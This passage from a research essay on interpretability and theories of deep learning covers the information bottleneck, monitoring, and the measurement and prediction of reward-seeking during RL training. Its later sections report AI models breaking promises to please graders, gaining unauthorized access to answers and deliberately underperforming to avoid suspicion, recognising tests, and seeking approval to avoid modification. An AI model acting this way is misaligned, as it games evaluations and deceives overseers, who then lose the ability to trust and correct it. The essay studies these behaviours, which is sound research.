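Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on a small network that sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 bins and treated activities in the same bin as identical. Each layer's information about the label rose early in training, and its information about the input then fell over a much longer period. They attributed this compression to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches, and believed it largely explained why deep networks work well on new data.

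The measured information depends on how activity is divided into bins. The network adds no noise, so two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activity, and a layer that distinguishes all 4,096 patterns carries the full 12 bits throughout training. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, first presented in 2018) showed how binning can create apparent compression. In a single tanh unit whose input follows a bell curve with variance 1, a weight of 0.05 keeps the activity near zero, so it fills only a few bins and gives about 1.7 bits. A weight of 1 spreads the activity over the whole range and gives 4.9 bits. With a weight of 1,000, almost every input lands in one of the two end bins, giving about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls.

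ReLU units have no upper limit, so large weights do not crowd their activities together in this way. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared. Tanh networks still compressed when trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new data. The hidden layer did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, as the original idea held, but this happened while the network was fitting the labels and not in a later phase.

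The original team replied during the paper's public review, in a comment titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that the team accused the critics of estimating information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression, but another group later found it in the disputed network using its own estimator. Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Geiger argued that most of the estimates really measured how tightly activities clustered, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data was stronger than the evidence for one.

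Lorenzen and colleagues avoided binning by training networks whose units could take only 256 values, which made the information finite and let them calculate it exactly for their data. On the original task, tanh networks compressed in the last hidden layer, while ReLU networks did not compress in any hidden layer. The 2017 result was therefore not just an artifact of binning, but it does not hold for networks in general.

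More recent work leaves the link between compression and performance in doubt. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with units that were either on or off. With two exceptions in the smallest data set, they measured only layers small enough for reliable estimates. Compression was common, but the correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and architecture. One likely reason is that a layer can lose information by discarding what is irrelevant or by failing to learn what is relevant.

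The theory has also returned in work on language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report that the representations of OLMo2 7B first expanded and then compressed during training, approaching a theoretical bound. They mostly measured information about single tokens, so some of the measured compression could come from the model using more of the wider context. Their estimator also assigns activations to random reference directions, which makes it sensitive to clustering, the same problem Geiger identified. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression where the standard theory fails, but it uses a reformulated objective, which needs its own support.

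Laughlin could use information to predict the response of a fly's cell because the cell itself has noise and a limited range. In the 2017 bottleneck study, the researchers in effect added the noise themselves when they chose the bins, and different bins can give a different result.

### Grading the theories

Researchers can apply the seven tests for a normative claim more strictly to small networks trained on artificial data than anyone has to a brain. For a frontier model, the hardest tests are checking that the result survives retraining and fixing the inputs in advance, which is hard because nobody knows the model's features or the hidden process behind its text.

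In the grades below, neural collapse fails the test against rival objectives because training with squared error also favours equal angles. Belief states fail the test of having few equally good solutions because someone has built a transformer that predicts perfectly without representing them linearly. The information bottleneck fails the same test because measures of information can't distinguish one geometry from another. The circle of months gets a mixed grade for disruption because changing it near the output changes a model's answer, but Llama does not use it for addition.

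| Test | Months from word statistics | Superposition | Belief states | Neural collapse | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ingredients fixed in advance | Pass | Toy networks only | Artificial data only | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Rivals predict something different | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Few equally good solutions | Pass | Mixed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 4. Survives changes to the model | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Fail |
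| 5. Explains the main features together | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Last layer only | Fail |
| 6. Correct new prediction | Pass | Toy networks only | Artificial data only | Mixed | Mixed |
| 7. Disruption does the expected harm | Mixed | Unclear | Some small networks | Unclear | Fail |

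## Which kind of theory does interpretability most need?

Researchers who disagree about what interpretability needs often have different tasks in mind. Reverse engineering helps most with existing models, while a theory of training helps most with models that haven't been trained yet.

### What researchers want

Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse engineering of trained networks. Researchers look for features, work out how successive layers combine them in circuits, and hope to find an algorithm that a person can follow. The best argument for starting here is that examining a network is much more reliable than reasoning about what it must be doing. Feucht and colleagues, for example, had to intervene on Llama to learn that it does not use its circular representation of the months to add.

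According to Simon and colleagues, interpretability research has recently split. An ambitious camp still wants a full explanatory theory, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants interventions for particular cases. For a pragmatist, a probe that catches dangerous requests is worth having even if nobody knows why the model has the direction it reads. People already rely on neural networks, and a complete explanation of one may be many years away.

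Simon and colleagues want a quantitative theory of learning, and hope it will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology. The remnants of hind legs inside some whales make little sense without knowing about the whale's ancestors, and parts of a network may be just as puzzling without an account of its training. They also want the theory to test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without proof: that features are directions, that features and circuits sit in particular components, that few features and circuits matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. They concede that such a theory will be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why engineers train networks to do it.

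Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training. Much of it draws on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, the theory gives each type of solution a score, and the type with the lowest score is the most probable:

n · L + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 40. After 1,000 examples the scores are 169 and 326, so a Bayesian learner favours the simple solution. After 10,000 they are 1,092 and 868, and the learner switches to the complex one. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so researchers have to check whether real training makes similar jumps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports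 such jumps in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares. The agent's regret, the reward it lost by acting less than perfectly, fell in sharp steps as its solution became more complex.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* for applying all three of Marr's levels. They would start from the training objective because people wrote it and so understand it better than anything else about the model. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also support using all three levels in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. They find that most earlier work concentrated on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

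Marr's levels have no obvious place for history, but another scheme that He and colleagues mention does have one. It comes from Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour and asked what mechanism causes a behaviour, what the behaviour is for, how it develops during the animal's life and how it evolved. Simon and colleagues, like the developmental researchers, want to explain training, which takes the place of both development and evolution in a network.

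Karkada and colleagues propose two closely linked research programmes. One would predict how optimization pressures produce representations and basic computations, as their own theory does for the circular representation of the months. The other would describe how these pieces connect inside a model to produce intelligent behaviour. The months example shows why neither can replace the other, since word statistics explain the circle but not how Llama uses it.

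### Explaining one answer

When Llama gave a wrong answer about months, patching often showed that it had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. Explaining a particular mistake this way, by finding the step that went wrong, requires knowledge of the mechanism.

The training objective is better at explaining patterns of mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe a study by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51 per cent for likely sentences and 13 per cent for unlikely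 strings of words.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a list has 29 letters and a model's count favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text. Combining these gives odds of ten to three in favour of 30, the wrong answer. If the list had 30 letters and the count favoured 30 over 29 by three to one, the odds would be thirty to one in favour of the right answer.

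This kind of prediction needs no access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. But it does not explain why GPT-4 got a particular list of 29 letters right, or where in the network the model came to favor the more common number. Ku and colleagues suggest using departures from an ideal to find what needs explaining at the other levels. For example, GPT-4's probability judgments about related events systematically broke the rules of probability, much as people's do, so something other than ideal inference must be producing them.

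### Monitoring and editing a deployed model

To edit one behaviour, an engineer needs to know which internal activity controls it and what else that activity affects. Gurnee and colleagues came close to editing a single behaviour when they disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks and changed little else.

Researchers can also edit a network successfully without tracing a circuit. In representation engineering, a top-down approach, they locate the representation of a concept and edit it directly. The pragmatic camp is right that a successful edit is useful whatever the explanation, but without one it is hard to predict when the edit will stop working. For example, the probes that Feucht and colleagues used to change Llama's answers about months failed on some questions.

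Theories of representation can also help engineers steer models. Wurgaft and colleagues changed Llama's answers more smoothly by moving its activations along the curve that represents the weekdays than by moving them in a straight line. Word statistics predict a curve, so an engineer who knows this will know to follow it.

The reasoning that some models write out before answering can help a monitor, but it can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found this harder than expected late in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities. In some scenarios, the model's reasoning about how it was being tested became so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model took itself to be in an alignment evaluation. A reliable monitor may therefore have to read activations as well as text.

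### Knowing which structures to look for

Theory is most useful to reverse engineers at the start of a search. A space of thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of patterns, and most tools find only the kind they were built to find. Sparse autoencoders are built to find separate directions, and when Bhalla and colleagues applied them to curves, the autoencoders split the curves into pieces. Few people would have searched a transformer's activations for a fractal if Shai and colleagues had not first calculated what an ideal predictor would track.

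Karkada and colleagues give another example, the 48 contiguous US states. The states are not evenly spaced, so the formula for the months does not apply. The researchers instead assumed that how often two states are mentioned together depends only on the distance between their centres, and calculated the resulting patterns numerically. The leading patterns vary slowly across the map, and similar ones appear in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model. Someone studying how a model answers questions about geography would know to look for a gently curved sheet.

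Such a prediction supplies a candidate, and an intervention has to show whether the model uses it.

### Predicting a changed training run

Researchers cannot tell what would have happened under different training just by inspecting a finished model. The strongest practical evidence for a theory of training concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent. With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists worked out a different way of scaling the settings with width that keeps the best learning rate almost constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at real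 widths.

This predicts a setting, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found a regularity closer to behaviour. The single largest component of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. That component also changed roughly linearly, so they could predict later training from early training. But this is a descriptive law for a run already under way, and it can't be used to predict what a different reward would produce.

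To learn how training will shape a model's behaviour, developers still mostly train the model and test it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and measured improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover. Such results are useful, but developers get them only after the training is done. The AI safety organization Apollo Research gave a similar reason for changing its priorities, writing in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now puts more effort into studying how trends in training shape behaviour.

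### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a safety problem that can be used to compare the different kinds of theory. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to predict what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

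Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and its developers prefer. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They ran this experiment at an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

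| Stage of the run | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The fall to 9 per cent suggests that its honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

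Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as a style of quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the model's choices changed much less over the run. Continued training therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

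### What a theory of reward-seeking predicts

These measurements show that reward-seeking rose in one run. To predict whether it will rise in another, theorists have borrowed an equation that George Price developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, w is how strongly training reinforces the response, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training reinforces responses with the trait more than those without it.

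Suppose 10 per cent of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader. These have an average reinforcement of 0.8, and the rest have 0.5. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reinforcement is 0.027, and the average reinforcement is 0.53. After one round the share rises by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15 per cent. After another round with the same reinforcement it is 22 per cent. If reasoning about the grader brought no extra reinforcement, its share would stay the same.

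*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a toy policy trained by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers gave the actions a second trait that did not affect the reward. This trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative, and the equation closely reproduced both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned.

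The equation is a form of accounting that holds for any trait once someone has measured the covariance. To predict a future run with the equation, a theorist has to estimate the covariance before training starts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the team hopes its measurements will help researchers compare and test them.

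One such argument, in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose a training run has 100 steps, and each step that reinforces a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.1. Before training, a strategy specific to an environment is 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. If all 100 steps are in one environment and reinforce both strategies equally, their ratio doesn't change and reward-seeking stays rare. If the steps are split evenly across ten environments, each specific strategy grows only 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking is reinforced at every step and grows almost 14,000-fold. Reward-seeking is then about five times as likely as the specific strategy in any environment. The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which is the main thing an experimenter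 would need to check.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over. The boundary between the conditions where it takes over and those where it doesn't is close to a power law. A researcher could test this directly by training several copies of a real model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and measuring reward-seeking in each copy with Højmark and colleagues' method. The theorist would have to publish the expected rates before the experiment.

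### What inspection can add

Even a successful theory of this kind would not establish what caused a particular action. The grader scores only outputs, so different internal processes that produce the same outputs receive the same reward.

Some of the differences matter for safety. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The second has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first type further, for example into models that pursue the reward for a whole training episode and models that pursue whatever reinforces a single action. The same training pressure could make any of these types common.

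A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals which process is at work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted on its preferences in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some transcripts they acted on its preferences without mentioning it. Behavioural tests are also limited, because models can recognize them. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

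To find out whether a particular action depended on the grader, researchers would have to locate the model's representation of the grader's preferences, change it without changing the representation of the developers' preferences, and see whether the action changed. Ehrlich and colleagues made this kind of edit in small transformers, replacing the belief about one process while keeping the belief about another. Nobody has shown that such an edit can be made as cleanly for graders in a large model, where the two kinds of preference may overlap. In work on deception, He and colleagues raise similar questions, including whether a model's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive are confined to particular parts of the network.

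### Are normative theories too coarse for safety?

One objection to theories based on objectives and training pressures is that they predict averages, while a disaster may need only one bad action. If such a theory correctly predicts that a model will deceive its users in one response out of 1,000, and the model gives a million responses a day, about 1,000 of them will be deceptive, but the theory cannot identify which. It may also miss the worst behaviours, because estimating how fast a trait spreads requires knowing how common it was at the start, and very rare traits are hard to measure.

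The objection is a good reason not to use such a theory as a monitor. It matters less before training, when there is no model to monitor and the developers are choosing between training plans. At that stage they need an average, because a plan that makes deception ten times as common is worse whichever responses turn out to be deceptive. The more serious problem for this purpose is that theories of reward-seeking have rarely been tested on large models.

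Simon and colleagues expect that more than one kind of theory will be needed. They compare their programme to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Explaining reward-seeking probably requires all three, because behaviour defines it, something inside the model causes it and training spreads it.

### Do mechanisms carry over to the next model?

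A different objection to reverse engineering is that developers replace their models every few months, so an explanation that took a year to find may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Zhong and colleagues showed that modest changes to a model's architecture can produce a different algorithm for the same arithmetic, and Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B.

Behavioural findings can also fail to carry over. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is one small study, and the two training runs may have differed in length, variety and starting model. Theories of reward-seeking hold that variety and the starting model both matter, so they could account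 for this result, but they would gain real support only by predicting in advance which models show the effect.

Reverse engineers can reply that their methods carry over to new models even when the mechanisms do not. Activation patching works on any transformer whose activations are available, and much of the work in a first study is finding out what to look for. Simon and colleagues also expect many mechanisms to recur across models, much as unrelated species evolve similar solutions to similar problems, though they admit nobody knows how widely this holds.

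A theory of training could help distinguish mechanisms that should recur across models from accidents of one model. For instance, the units that add numbers in Llama have periods such as 10 and 100, perhaps because people write numbers in base 10. If so, other models trained on ordinary text should have units with the same periods. Small models trained on text with every number rewritten in base 12 should instead develop periods such as 12 and 144, and they might use their circular representation of the months to add.
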